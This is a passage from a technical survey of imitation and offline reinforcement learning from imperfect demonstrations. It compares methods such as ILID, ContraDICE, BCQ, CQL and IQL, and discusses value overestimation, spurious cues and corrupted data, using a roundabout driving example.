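| Kitchen (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Simulated robots, camera images (4) | 16 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 48 |
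| Robot arm, camera images (3) | 21 | 18 | 27 | 27 | 56 |

ILID came first on every task except Hopper. Its advantage was largest in the mazes, where the learner needs a route from an unfamiliar place to the expert's path. Increasing K improved the results until they levelled off.

Other groups have found smaller gains from ILID. In 2025 tests by Hoang, Mai and colleagues on the same simulated hand, ILID averaged only 1. They report using a single expert trajectory, whereas Yue and colleagues had ten per hand task, so ILID may need several demonstrations to recognize expert states. In the RISE study, ILID's average success rate on the eight simulated combinations was 28%, compared with 16% for cloning the demonstrations and 47% for RISE.

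Part of RISE's advantage may come from combining trajectories. If one auxiliary drive gets halfway back to the expert's path and another covers the rest, a value function can join them. ILID discards the first drive because it never reaches an expert state. ILID also cannot distinguish a safe route from a risky one that happened to succeed. A driver who forces their way into a short gap without crashing soon reaches normal states, so ILID could keep the risky action in an unfamiliar situation. If no auxiliary drive reaches an expert state, ILID cannot select any auxiliary data.

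### Learning from explicitly bad examples

Recordings of crashes or traffic violations tell the learner what to avoid. In their 2025 paper, Hoang and colleagues add a small set of labeled bad trajectories to the demonstrations and the unlabeled data. Their method, ContraDICE, minimizes

KL(d ‖ d_E) − α KL(d ‖ d_B),

where d_B is the occupancy of the bad data. The policy moves towards the expert and away from the bad examples.

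The objective is convex as long as α is at most 1, although subtracting a divergence usually makes a problem hard to optimize. Both divergences contain the sum Σ d log d, so the objective is (1 − α) Σ d log d plus terms that are linear in d. At α = 1, only the linear terms remain and the best policy tends to favour a single action, as with the objective of adversarial density regression.

With a single state, the solution is proportional to

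d_E(a)^(1/(1−α)) / d_B(a)^(α/(1−α)).

Suppose the driver takes action C in every labeled bad drive at the roundabout, so the estimated bad density is 0.97 for C and 0.01 for each other action. With α = 0.5, these bad examples make D 97 times as likely as C under the policy, although the two have the same estimated expert density. D is still very rare, at about 0.015%. The bad examples also raise the probability of A, the expert's favourite action, to 95%, which exaggerates the expert's preference for it.

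As in DemoDICE, a value function carries this information back to earlier states, and the last step is weighted cloning. Other methods weight a record by how much its estimated value Q(s, a) exceeds the state's value V(s). ContraDICE uses Q alone because estimating V adds error. In theory this gives the same policy, since V is the same for every action in a state. But a neural network shares parameters across states, so dropping V also gives high-value states more influence.

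The tests used 18 data sets. For the simulated robots, the learner had one expert trajectory, ten bad ones, and an unlabeled set of random or medium-quality runs with 30 expert trajectories mixed in. The hand and kitchen data followed the same design. These scores are normalized and averaged over all 18 data sets.

| Method | Uses labeled bad data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, demonstrations | No | 2.9 |
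| Cloning, unlabeled data | No | 26.4 |
| SMODICE | No | 21.2 |
| ILID | No | 32.4 |
| ContraDICE without bad data | No | 78.8 |
| DWBC adapted for bad data | Yes | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE | Yes | 94.1 |

The method achieves most of its lead over earlier methods without the bad data, which add another 15 points. On one data set for moving a ball, the bad data raised the score from 34.5 to 92.1. One bad trajectory was enough for good performance. The adapted version of DWBC performed poorly, which shows that labels for bad behaviour do not always help.

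ContraDICE also needs correct labels, because it treats everything in the bad set as something to avoid. If that set included an ordinary drive that ends in a crash, the drive's many correct actions would count as things to avoid too. The comparison with the good data limits the damage for actions the expert takes often, but not for those the expert takes rarely.

### Language critiques

A numerical score does not show why an action is wrong or how to correct it. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with a short text for each record. The text describes progress on the task, whether the action is good, and which way to move. Hand-written rules generate it from features such as the distance to an object or whether the gripper is closed.

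A small language model then learns to predict the text from the state and action. Next, the learner freezes this model and trains a policy on the demonstrations with the usual cloning loss plus a second term,

max{0, L(policy's action) − L(expert's action)},

where L is the language model's loss when it predicts the expert's text from the given action. If the text is "move left towards the lid" and the policy moves right, the text becomes less likely and the penalty rises. Gradients pass through the language model to the policy, so the policy learns which way to correct its action. The finished policy runs without the language model.

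Across eight tasks, the critiques raised the average success rate of a simple cloned policy from 72% to 79%. Nearly 90% of the gain came from sweeping a block, closing a box and pushing two blocks to their targets. The critiques also raised a diffusion policy's average from 79% to 83%. ILID did better than the simple policy with critiques on three tasks, by about 1 point in a maze, 2 points for sweeping and 10 points for moving a ball (81% against 71%).

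Yang and colleagues tested why the critiques help on the box task. Cloning succeeded 55% of the time without critiques and 80% with accurate ones. Randomly shuffled critiques gave 56%, so the content matters. Replacing the text with fixed categories gave 82%, which suggests that the structured information is what helps on this task, rather than the wording. The categories did less well on average over the eight tasks, at 74%.

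Much of that information comes from the people who wrote the rules. When the critiques came instead from o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model released in 2025, the same small language model reached only 55%. These critiques agreed with the rules on the direction of movement in just 19% of cases. The method is therefore attractive when someone can write reliable rules for a task, but comparisons with methods that lack such rules partly reflect this extra knowledge.

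### Which method suits which data

| Data available | Method to try | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary data with a good share of expert behaviour | Importance-weighted cloning or DWBC | The classifier recognizes expert behaviour in new states |
| Good auxiliary data, but little at expert level | Action ranker | Recorded actions are better than random ones |
| Demonstrations without actions | SMODICE | The auxiliary data show how to reach the expert's states |
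| Poor data that often lead back to the expert's states | ILID | Single trajectories contain the whole route back |
| Poor data with routes back in separate pieces | RISE | The task tolerates some imprecision |
| Auxiliary data of unknown quality | ROIDA | The classifier's rewards and the value estimates are sound |
| Several levels of known quality | SPRINQL | The ranking is reliable and the lower levels are large |
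| A few labeled bad trajectories | ContraDICE | The labels are right and α is below 1 |
| Rules that can describe good and bad actions | Language critiques | The rules are accurate, especially about movement |
| Auxiliary data that never come near the expert's states | Cloning the demonstrations | More demonstrations are the best way to improve |

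## Overestimated values for actions the data do not contain

Overestimation has two meanings in this field. Zhang and colleagues write that cloning overestimates the state-action pairs in its training data, meaning that the policy gives those pairs too much probability. For example, a policy cloned from the ten roundabout demonstrations takes A with probability 0.8, while the expert takes it with probability 0.7. In offline reinforcement learning, overestimation means that a value function assigns too high a value to an action, especially one that the data do not contain. Imitation methods that attach rewards to records and then run offline reinforcement learning, such as ORIL and RISE, inherit this second problem.

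### How the error arises and grows

Each record shows that action a in state s earned a reward r and led to a new state s′. The Bellman update moves the action's estimated value, Q(s, a), towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′.

The reward comes from the data, but the second term is the highest value the learner estimates for any action in s′, including actions that nobody in the data tried there.

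Suppose the learner has only the ten demonstrations, and the reward slightly favours brisk driving, so that B earns 0.9 and A earns 1. If we describe actions by peak acceleration, as before, a network that fits a straight line to these two values predicts 0.8 for D and 1.1 for C. The true value of C is 0, but the maximum still picks C, and the update passes the false value of 1.1 back to the states before the give-way line.

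An online learner would soon try C, nearly crash and lower its estimate. An offline learner never gets a record of C, so the estimate goes uncorrected. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this kind of mistake extrapolation error and note that it can even be useful online, because it encourages exploration. The error can be positive or negative, but taking the maximum over actions favours those with positive errors.

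A simple calculation shows how large the bias can become. Suppose every state offers ten actions with a true value of 0, and the learner's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54. With γ = 0.99, the update passes 1.52 of this to the previous state. If each round of updates brings fresh errors, the bias follows

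new bias = 0.99 × (old bias + 1.54).

It is about 3 after two rounds and 97 after a hundred, and it settles near 152. A policy that earned a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a value of only 100.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, call this bootstrapping error, because the learner updates its estimates using other estimates. Errors in a real network are not independent, so 152 is only an illustration. In practice the values may grow more slowly, or they may grow without limit.

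### The original experiment

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper and other simulated robots with DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. Another DDPG agent collected each data set, and the learner had the true rewards.

| Data set | Records | How the agent collected it |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | 1,000,000 | Everything it did during training, with a lot of noise added to its actions |
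| Concurrent | Up to 1,000,000 | Its experience during training, shared with the offline learner as it arrived |
| Imitation | 1,000,000 | Runs of the fully trained agent |
| Imperfect demonstrations | 100,000 | Runs of the trained agent with 30% random actions and noise on the rest |

Each experiment used five random seeds, and the policy was tested every 5,000 steps over ten episodes. The value estimates were checked against the return the current policy actually earned when run from 100 recorded state-action pairs. The results appear as graphs, without exact scores.

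On the first three data sets, the offline learner did much worse than the agent that collected the data. The concurrent test is the most informative, because both agents trained on the same records at the same time and the offline learner still did worse in every run. The collecting agent had an advantage because the data reflected its own choices, and so showed when it had overrated an action.

On the imitation data, the value estimates diverged and the learner failed, even with a million expert records. Good data do not prevent this error because they do not show what happens after bad actions. Records of careful driving, for example, do not show the consequences of reckless driving.

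Broad data can protect against this overestimation, at least on small problems. DDPG learned successfully from 5,000 steps of random behaviour on two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, whereas cloning that behaviour would have produced a random policy.

### Restricting the learner to recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues propose batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) as a remedy. A variational autoencoder trained on the data generates ten actions for a state, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the learner takes the one with the highest value. The Bellman update selects actions in the same way. BCQ also trains two value networks and gives the lower estimate a weight of 0.75 and the higher one 0.25. Estimates of 10 and 14 therefore combine to 11, which penalizes actions whose two estimates differ.

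BCQ is a form of behavioral cloning if it has one suggested action and cannot adjust it, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning if the suggestions and adjustments are unlimited. Allowing larger adjustments on the imitation data lowered the returns and made the value estimates less stable.

In the ten-action example, limiting the maximum to three actions reduces the long-run bias from 152 to about 84. Most of the benefit comes from having data on those three actions. If the data reduce the standard deviation of the errors in those actions' estimated values to 0.1, the bias falls further, to about 8.

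BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data in all four tests. Cloning did best on the pure expert data but poorly on the imperfect demonstrations, where BCQ far outperformed the noisy demonstrator. BCQ could separate the good actions from the random ones because it was given the true rewards, which an imitation learner lacks.

The restriction also worked better than a measure of uncertainty. Fujimoto and colleagues trained ensembles of four and ten value networks and chose actions on which the networks agreed. This stabilized the values but did not keep the policy close to the expert's actions. However, BCQ's values sometimes became unstable on HalfCheetah after slight changes to its settings.

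*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern on Atari games. Existing methods did worse than the policy that had collected the data, and a version of BCQ for discrete actions beat them all.

Kumar and colleagues' method, BEAR, restricts the policy to the support of the data. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) gives the constraint as

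π(a | s) = 0 whenever μ(a | s) < ε,

where μ is the policy behind the data and ε is a threshold. Within the support, the policy can choose any probabilities it likes.

The alternative is to penalize the divergence between the two policies, but this also penalizes rare actions inside the support. Over all 110 roundabout records, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data is 1.06 for a policy that always takes A, 0.79 for one that always takes C and 2.40 for one that always takes D. The penalty therefore favours reckless driving, although all three actions are in the data. Wu and colleagues argue that a divergence penalty may not match the support, and so may fail to exclude unfamiliar actions.

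Their own method, Supported Policy Optimization, bases its penalty on the estimated density instead, but it still penalizes the policy more for choosing D than for choosing C, because D has a lower density.

A hard threshold also has a drawback, because with ε = 0.1 it would exclude D, which makes up 9% of the records, and keep C, which makes up 45%. A support constraint only prevents guesses about actions without data, so the learner still needs accurate rewards to reject bad actions that the data contain.

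### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) leaves the choice of actions open and changes the values instead. Its method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

α × (E[log Σ exp Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, a)]).

The sum is over all actions, the first average is over recorded states, and the second is over recorded state-action pairs. The first term is a smooth version of the maximum, so reducing it lowers whichever values are highest. The second term raises the values of recorded actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the Bellman update also ties the values of recorded actions to their observed rewards, but not the values of unseen actions, which mostly fall. Under mild conditions, the resulting estimates for the actions the policy takes are on average lower than their true values.

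The price is that CQL also undervalues rare actions that are good. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states how much CQL undervalues a policy if there are no approximation errors. For a single decision, with p(a) as the share of the data that contains action a, the amount is

α Σ (π(a) − p(a))² / p(a).

For a policy that always takes one action, this equals α(1/p − 1). The table applies it to all 110 roundabout records with α = 0.12.

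| Policy | Share of the data | True value | CQL's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.35 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Always B | 0.11 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Always C | 0.45 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Always D | 0.09 | 1 | −0.20 |

D now ranks below C, although the learner was trained on the true reward of both. This matters for data of mixed quality, where expert actions may be rare. The same paper reports that CQL performed worse on Walker2d and HalfCheetah as the share of random records mixed with the expert data rose. The penalty may explain this, though a larger random share may also have left fewer expert records to learn from.

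### Never asking about unseen actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced, avoids evaluating unseen actions altogether. It trains a second value function, V(s), on recorded actions alone, by minimizing

|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The indicator 1(u < 0) is 1 if the recorded action is worse than V(s) and 0 otherwise, so better actions get weight τ and worse ones get weight 1 − τ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that V(s) is the mean value of the recorded actions at τ = 0.5 and approaches their maximum value as τ approaches 1.

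Of the 110 roundabout records, 60 have a value of 1 and 50 have a value of 0. V is 0.55 at τ = 0.5, 0.74 at 0.7, 0.92 at 0.9 and 0.99 at 0.99. The Bellman target becomes r + γV(s′), so the update never uses an estimated value for an unseen action. IQL then trains the policy by weighted cloning, with weights exp(β(Q − V)), where β controls how strongly it favours high values.

A low τ lets bad actions lower a state's estimated value, while a high τ makes the estimate depend on a few records and their noise. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high τ reduced IQL's total return by 16%. Four other implementation changes, such as leaving out reward normalization, each reduced it by 14% to 17%.

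The weighted cloning step can also favor frequent actions too strongly. With β = 1, the policy at the roundabout would choose C more often than D, with probabilities of 0.23 and 0.13, because C has five times as many records as D. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes InAC, a method that divides each weight by the action's estimated density in the data to cancel the effect of frequency. The probability of C would then fall to 0.11, and that of D would rise to 0.30.

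Fu, Wu and Boulet (2022), in *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents*, replaced IQL's cloning step with one that searches for high-value actions, with a penalty for leaving the data. IQL's total score over nine D4RL locomotion tasks rose from 690 to 759, with gains on every task. Letting a policy move slightly outside the data can therefore improve its performance, despite the risk of overestimated values.

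### How the remedies compare

The established remedies score similarly on D4RL. In the same study, CQL averaged 78 over the nine tasks, IQL 77, TD3+BC 75 and COMBO 74. TD3+BC keeps the policy near the data with a simple cloning term, and COMBO adds simulated experience from a learned model to CQL.

Methods could score well without accurate value functions. Fu, Wu and Boulet compared each method's ranking of a set of actions with that of a near-optimal agent trained online. The rank correlations were between −0.06 and 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the best-performing method often had one of the lower correlations. Preventing disastrous choices seems to matter more on these tasks than estimating values accurately.

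They also used the disagreement among networks that predict the next state to measure how unfamiliar each policy's actions were. In all nine tasks, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC chose actions that were more familiar than the typical record. COMBO chose less familiar actions, with mixed results. On HalfCheetah's medium data, it scored 55, compared with 47 to 49 for the others. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, its actions were about six times as unfamiliar as the typical record, and it scored 85, compared with 105 to 110 for the others.

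More recent results on robot manipulation show larger differences. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* also tests other offline methods on its eight simulated combinations of task and data, without true rewards. SQIL, run offline with no protection against overestimation, succeeded in 2% of attempts on average, CQL in 12%, and IDQL, the method that RISE builds on, in 23%. IDQL is a version of IQL that picks the best of several actions sampled from a diffusion model. On the three real-robot tasks, SQIL and CQL never succeeded, while IDQL had some success on two.

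This ranking supports learning only from recorded actions, although the methods also train different kinds of policy. CQL also did worse than cloning the demonstrations, so correcting for overestimation does not guarantee that using a value function will improve on cloning. RISE's gains from widening the range of actions show that staying very close to the data also hurt performance here.

### Learned rewards add a second error

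All these remedies assume that the recorded rewards are correct. In imitation, the rewards come from a classifier or from a rule such as "1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else", and they can be wrong even for actions that appear often in the data.

If a learned reward is 0.1 too high at every step, the value is 10 too high when γ = 0.99. Maximizing over actions makes the overestimate worse because it favors actions whose rewards are overestimated. Suppose each state has ten recorded actions that are equally good, and their learned rewards have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner picks the action with the highest error, which averages 0.154, so the value is about 15 too high.

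Restricting the policy to recorded actions does not help, because these errors are in the rewards of recorded actions. IQL would pass them from state to state just as it does true rewards. CQL may lower the inflated values, but it penalizes actions according to how rare they are, and a common action such as C can also have a wrong reward. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that methods based on the Bellman update can accumulate the errors of a poor reward. The density estimates in their own method, adversarial density regression, may also be wrong, but the method does not add up those errors over future steps.

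### Whether cloning avoids the problem

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that one-step cloning eliminates the problem of unfamiliar states and actions, because it trains only on recorded pairs. The claim is correct for values, since cloning learns no value function and so has no inflated values to maximize. This fits the BCQ experiment, where DDPG failed on a million expert records and cloning did best.

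But the finished policy has to act in every state it reaches, even those missing from the data. Suppose the demonstrations show a car at about 23 km/h stopping for a cyclist. The driver brakes at 1 m/s² when the cyclist is 20 metres away and at 2 m/s² at 10 metres. A policy that extrapolates linearly from these two cases brakes at 2.5 m/s² if a cyclist appears 5 metres away. Stopping in time would take 4 m/s², so the car hits the cyclist. The policy extrapolated badly without overestimating any value, and on a longer drive such mistakes compound.

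To support their claim, Zhang and colleagues present heatmaps for Hopper and Walker2d. They trained their method on five demonstrations and the medium data, and trained IQL and CQL on the same records with the true rewards. They then took the last 20 states of one expert trajectory and recorded the action each policy would choose in each state. They reduced every action to a single number and plotted the covariances among each policy's 20 actions and the expert's 20.

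This test cannot support the claim, because all 20 states come from the expert's data. It doesn't show what a policy does after it drifts to other states. It also doesn't measure overestimation, because it compares actions, not values. IQL and CQL are trained to achieve a high return, and an action that differs from the expert's may be just as good. Another plot, which compares 500 of the policy's actions with the expert's, also uses only expert states.

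Zhang and colleagues' interpretation of the heatmaps is also doubtful. One quarter of each map compares the policy's actions with one another, another compares the expert's actions with one another, and the other two compare the policy's actions with the expert's. They look for high values in the first two quarters and low values in the others, but a policy that copied the expert perfectly would make all four quarters identical. They also used the best-performing version of their policy for this test, and 20 states is a very small sample.

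The RISE study is a better test because its robot starts from a wider range of positions than the demonstrations cover. In five of its simulated comparisons, the extra data were undirected play that covered this wider range. Cloning only the demonstrations succeeded in 14% of attempts on average, and cloning all the data succeeded in less than 1%. With the same data, RISE reached 49% and IDQL only 14%, so avoiding unseen actions in training was not enough for IDQL either.

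## How a learner comes to copy the wrong behaviour, and how to detect it

Training can go as intended and still produce a bad policy if the weights or the demonstrations favour the wrong behaviour. The classifier may rely on an irrelevant cue, for example, or the expert demonstrations may contain mistakes. Faults or attacks may also have corrupted the records, and human demonstrators often differ in skill.

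### Irrelevant cues

Suppose all ten roundabout demonstrations took place in dry weather, while 80 of the 100 auxiliary records show rain. A classifier given camera images can then separate most of the data by road surface. If it uses only the surface, the density ratio is 1/0.2 = 5 for every dry record and 0 for every wet one. If the 20 dry auxiliary records have the usual mix of actions, half of them show C (accelerating into a gap that is too short), and a policy cloned from the weighted records takes C half the time.

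Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found this kind of mistake in GAIL, the online method that trains a policy against a classifier. They used simulated robot arms, camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. One version of GAIL learned to lift a red block, but failed when the scene also contained two irrelevant blocks. The classifier had memorized where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration. When the researchers started the learner's attempts from those same positions, the classifier could no longer use them to identify the expert, and the learner did much better. In another test, a difference in gripper colour was enough to make the learner worse.

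A test on 25 new demonstrations showed that the classifier had memorized its training demonstrations. Its output approached 1 on those but fell below 0.5 on the new ones, so it classified the new ones as the learner's attempts.

The remedy uses frames from the start of each episode, before the expert or the learner has done anything useful. Only irrelevant features can separate these frames, so the classifier should not be able to tell them apart. It maximizes

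G(expert, learner) − 1(accuracy ≥ ½) × G(early expert frames, early learner frames),

where G is the usual GAIL objective and the accuracy is that on the early frames. The second term is zero while the accuracy is below one half. Above that, it penalizes the classifier for separating the early frames.

On the task with the extra blocks, this raised the reward from about 30 to about 180, out of a maximum of 200. The method also needed random changes to the images, such as cropping and brightness shifts. Without them, the reward was only about 10. The first ten frames of each episode were enough for every task.

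*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* adapts the idea to fixed data by taking the first ten steps of every episode in both data sets. At the roundabout, these steps might show cars waiting at the give-way line, where the two sets can differ in weather or camera angle but not yet in driving. The method would do harm if the auxiliary drives began in a position relevant to the task, such as past the line, because the classifier would learn to ignore that position.

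### Mistakes in the expert set

Weighting by the density ratio reproduces the proportions in the demonstrations, including any mistakes. If two of the ten roundabout demonstrations showed C, the weighted policy would take C 20% of the time, no matter how many auxiliary records it had.

*Imitating the Imperfect* tests a much worse case, in which at least half the demonstrations are bad and nobody knows which. Six simulated demonstrators supplied 5,000 records each. Every record came from either a fully trained policy or an early, much weaker version of it. In one test, the share of good records ranged from 10% to 90% between demonstrators and averaged 50%. In the other, it ranged from 5% to 15% and averaged 10%.

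The paper's method, LEOS-IL, trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator each record came from. Suppose two drivers supply the same number of records, and 90% of the first driver's records are good but only 10% of the second's are. Then the first driver supplied 90% of the good records and 10% of the bad ones, so a record that looks like the first driver's is probably good.

These shares are unknown, so the learner starts with random guesses. It trains a scoring model based on the guesses, counts how many of each demonstrator's records score above 0.5, and uses the counts to update the guesses. If the estimated shares end up almost equal, it starts again. The procedure can separate two kinds of record but cannot identify which kind is good, so an expert has to label a few. The main tests used five labels, but a single label worked about as well.

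LEOS-IL then trains a policy online with the scores as rewards, and keeps correcting the scores as it goes. The table gives average returns.

| Robot | Good records | Cloning, all records | GAIL, all records | GAIL, good records only | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 50% | 1,342 | 1,387 | 5,660 | 6,085 |
| HalfCheetah | 50% | 2,318 | 3,036 | 9,278 | 8,751 |
| Swimmer | 50% | 21 | 77 | 294 | 305 |
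| Walker2d | 50% | 308 | 949 | 3,703 | 3,959 |
| Ant | 10% | 1,473 | 1,440 | 5,542 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 3,754 | 3,163 | 9,194 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 10% | 28 | 37 | 244 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 10% | 437 | 738 | 3,533 | 2,962 |

Cloning did badly even when half the records were good. On Ant it scored 1,342, barely above the weak policy's 1,266 and far below the good policy's 6,766. A method that assumes most demonstrations are good scored only 102.

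Bad records that the model accepted as good did the most damage. In the 10% test on Walker2d, the model accepted 2,965 good records and 4,047 bad ones in the first round of scoring. Later corrections raised the share of good records among those accepted from 43% to 92%. On Ant, leaving out these corrections cut the return from 5,932 to 3,316.

Accepting too few records is safer than accepting too many. On Ant, where 10% of the records were good, the learner earned 5,888 when it kept the top 5% by score and 5,932 when it kept the top 10%, but only 3,663 at 15% and 1,757 at 20%. The main tests kept exactly the true share of good records, which a real user would not know. A user who relied on the method's own first estimate for Ant, which averaged about 20%, would have got the worst of these results.

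An offline learner could use the scores but not the online corrections, which took three million steps in the simulator. Real data would also be harder to sort, because people make different mistakes, whereas all the bad records here came from one weak policy. With camera images, a classifier might recognize a driver by the car's interior instead of by the driving.

### Corrupted and poisoned records

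Records can also be wrong because a sensor failed or someone tampered with them. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Sundara Pandian and Baheri, 2025) addresses this with a small set of verified trajectories. A classifier compares whole trajectories in the main data with the verified ones, and each trajectory's weight is its density ratio, clipped to between 0.001 and 2. The policy trains only on the weighted main data.

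In the roundabout example, each record is its own trajectory and the ten demonstrations are the verified set. Clipping lowers A's weight from 2.67 to 2 and leaves B's at 2. The policy then takes A 75% of the time instead of 80%, and B 25% instead of 20%. C keeps less than 0.1% of the total weight.

If a share α of the main data is corrupted, no trajectory's true weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). Limiting weights to 2 therefore causes no error unless more than half the data are corrupted. With 80% corrupted, the limit must be at least 5. Sundara Pandian and Baheri describe their error bound as independent of the amount of corruption, but this holds only if the limit is high enough, and a higher limit makes the bound looser. One term in the bound is proportional to (1 + limit)², so it is four times as large at a limit of 5 as at 2.

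Researchers corrupted 20% to 100% of the trajectories for four simulated robots by adding noise to the states or actions, shuffling the later next-state records, or reversing positive rewards. Weighted cloning kept over 80% of its original performance with up to 60% of the data corrupted, while plain cloning fell below half of its original performance with about 40% corrupted.

Some of the results are hard to explain, however. On HalfCheetah, weighted cloning still earned over 10,000 when every trajectory had noisy actions, even though the main data then contain no clean trajectories to favour and the policy does not train on the verified ones. A return of 10,000 is also a normalized score of about 83, nearly twice what plain cloning usually gets on the data set named in the paper. The results for moderate corruption are more plausible, because the main data still contain some clean trajectories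 to weight more heavily.

Older work tried to do without a verified set. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) gives low weights to demonstrations that make the learned policy more random. In a small grid world, the method gave equal weight to two correct demonstrations and no weight to an adversarial one. On two classical control tasks, it failed once the adversarial demonstrations outnumbered the correct ones.

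In the roundabout example, consistency is a poor guide to which records to trust, because the reckless drivers are more consistent than the expert. If a method had to select 50 of the 110 records and minimize the policy's randomness, it would choose the 50 C records, because a policy that always takes C has no randomness. A few verified demonstrations prevent this, provided they really are clean.

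Trajectories whose weights are at the lower limit are worth checking for corruption. If they all come from one car or one week, a faulty sensor is a more likely cause than a bad driver.

### Demonstrators of different skill

The robomimic data from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) includes skill labels, but they are coarse, because a skilled person can give a poor demonstration and a clumsy person can show a useful recovery. More recent methods therefore try to measure how each demonstration affects the robot's success.

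*CUPID* (2025) does this with influence functions, which estimate how a policy would change if one training example counted slightly more. In the standard form, the influence of a demonstration on the expected return J is

∇Jᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ log π(demonstration),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The last two factors give the change in the policy's parameters, and the first turns it into a change in return. Test runs of the policy supply the estimate of ∇J. CUPID uses the results to remove harmful demonstrations or to choose the most useful new ones. In tests on real robots, it also helped to isolate spurious correlations in the data.

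The roundabout policy cloned from all 110 records has an expected reward of 0.55. One extra C record would lower that reward by about 0.005, and one extra A, B or D record would raise it by about 0.004. So this method can tell C from D (waiting for the next gap), which a classifier trained on the ten demonstrations cannot do.

The method needs enough test drives, though. The policy takes D only 9% of the time, so ten drives have a 39% chance of including no D. In that case, the basic estimate gives D the same negative influence as C. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also warns that CUPID's scores can vary a lot with few test runs. Scoring a full set of demonstrations also takes about as much computation as training the policy.

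*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) proposes Demo-SCORE, which uses the robot's own attempts to estimate which demonstrations are poor, then removes them. Policies trained on the remaining demonstrations were more robust than those trained on all of them, in simulation and on real robots. The method needs a first policy that sometimes succeeds, or at least completes parts of the task. That policy may be unable to reproduce every strategy that people demonstrated, and removing demonstrations can leave the robot familiar with fewer states. The paper recommends the method for the final stage of training, not for pretraining on broad data.

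Both methods require someone to run an imperfect policy and judge the results. That may be acceptable for a robot arm that folds towels, but not for a car that takes C in 45% of cases.

### Checks on the weights

Five checks can reveal these problems, starting with the cheapest. The first four need only the recorded data.

**A person can review the records with the highest weights** by watching a sample of them alongside a random sample of the rest. If the highly weighted records share a date, a car or a type of weather, the classifier may be using an irrelevant cue. Even a small sample can expose bad selection. In the Walker2d test with 10% good records, only 43% of the accepted records were good, so five chosen at random from them would have included at least one bad record 98.5% of the time. The reviewer has to be able to recognize a bad record, which is easier with driving videos than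 with joint angles.

**The classifier should be tested on expert trajectories it has not seen.** A large gap between training and held-out scores is a sign of memorization. With ten demonstrations, one can hold out two at a time and train five times. Each held-out demonstration should be a whole drive, because neighbouring moments in a drive look almost the same. The test can miss a cue that all the demonstrations share. If every demonstration took place in dry weather, for example, a classifier that recognizes dry roads will pass. At least one held-out drive should therefore come from a different day and car.

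**Calculate the effective sample size.** This is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

summed over the weighted records. It estimates how many equally weighted records would give the same amount of random error. With density ratios as weights, the 100 auxiliary records at the roundabout have a Σw of 100 and a Σw² of 253.3, which gives an effective sample size of 39.5. If one record had a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1, it would be only 3.9, and the policy would depend heavily on that record.

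| Weights on the 100 auxiliary records | Effective sample size | C's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 39.5 | 0% |
| Density ratio, clipped at 2 | 40.1 | 0.1% |
| Discriminator-Weighted Behavioural Cloning | 52.2 | 13% |
| Weather only | 20 | 50% |
| All equal | 100 | 50% |

A very low effective number of records is a warning sign, but a high number doesn't prove the weights are good, because weighting all records equally gives the highest number and still produces a bad policy. When each drive supplies hundreds of similar records, it is better to add up the weights within each drive first and then calculate the effective number of drives.

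**One test is to retrain the classifier with a different auxiliary mixture.** In the weather example, one could keep only the 20 dry auxiliary records. Weather then no longer separates the data sets, so the classifier has to use the actions. The weight of the dry C records falls from 5 to 0. If the classifier had been using the actions all along, the weights would hardly have changed. Żołna and colleagues did something similar when they started the learner's attempts from the block positions in the demonstrations.

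Some changes to the mixture, such as adding more C records, should alter the weights but not the policy. If the policy changes noticeably, the classifier or the assumed share of expert data needs rechecking.

One way to detect wrongly copied behaviour is to test the policy from states off the expert's path, which requires a simulator or a safe place to practise. The test should include starting positions at various distances from the demonstrated ones and changes in conditions such as lighting. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, did this with a low-cost robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. The two starting positions with the lowest success rates, 22% and 25%, were 60 and 38 millimetres from the nearest ball position in the smallest training set. The position with the highest success rate, 45%, was 9 millimetres away. These results suggest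 a link between distance and failure, but ten positions are too few to be certain.

Lighting had a clearer effect on one type of policy. In the room's ordinary light, which was dimmer than the light in the demonstrations, these policies moved the arm at all in only 2 of 50 attempts. In brighter light, they moved it in 16 of 50.

### Why low prediction error is not enough

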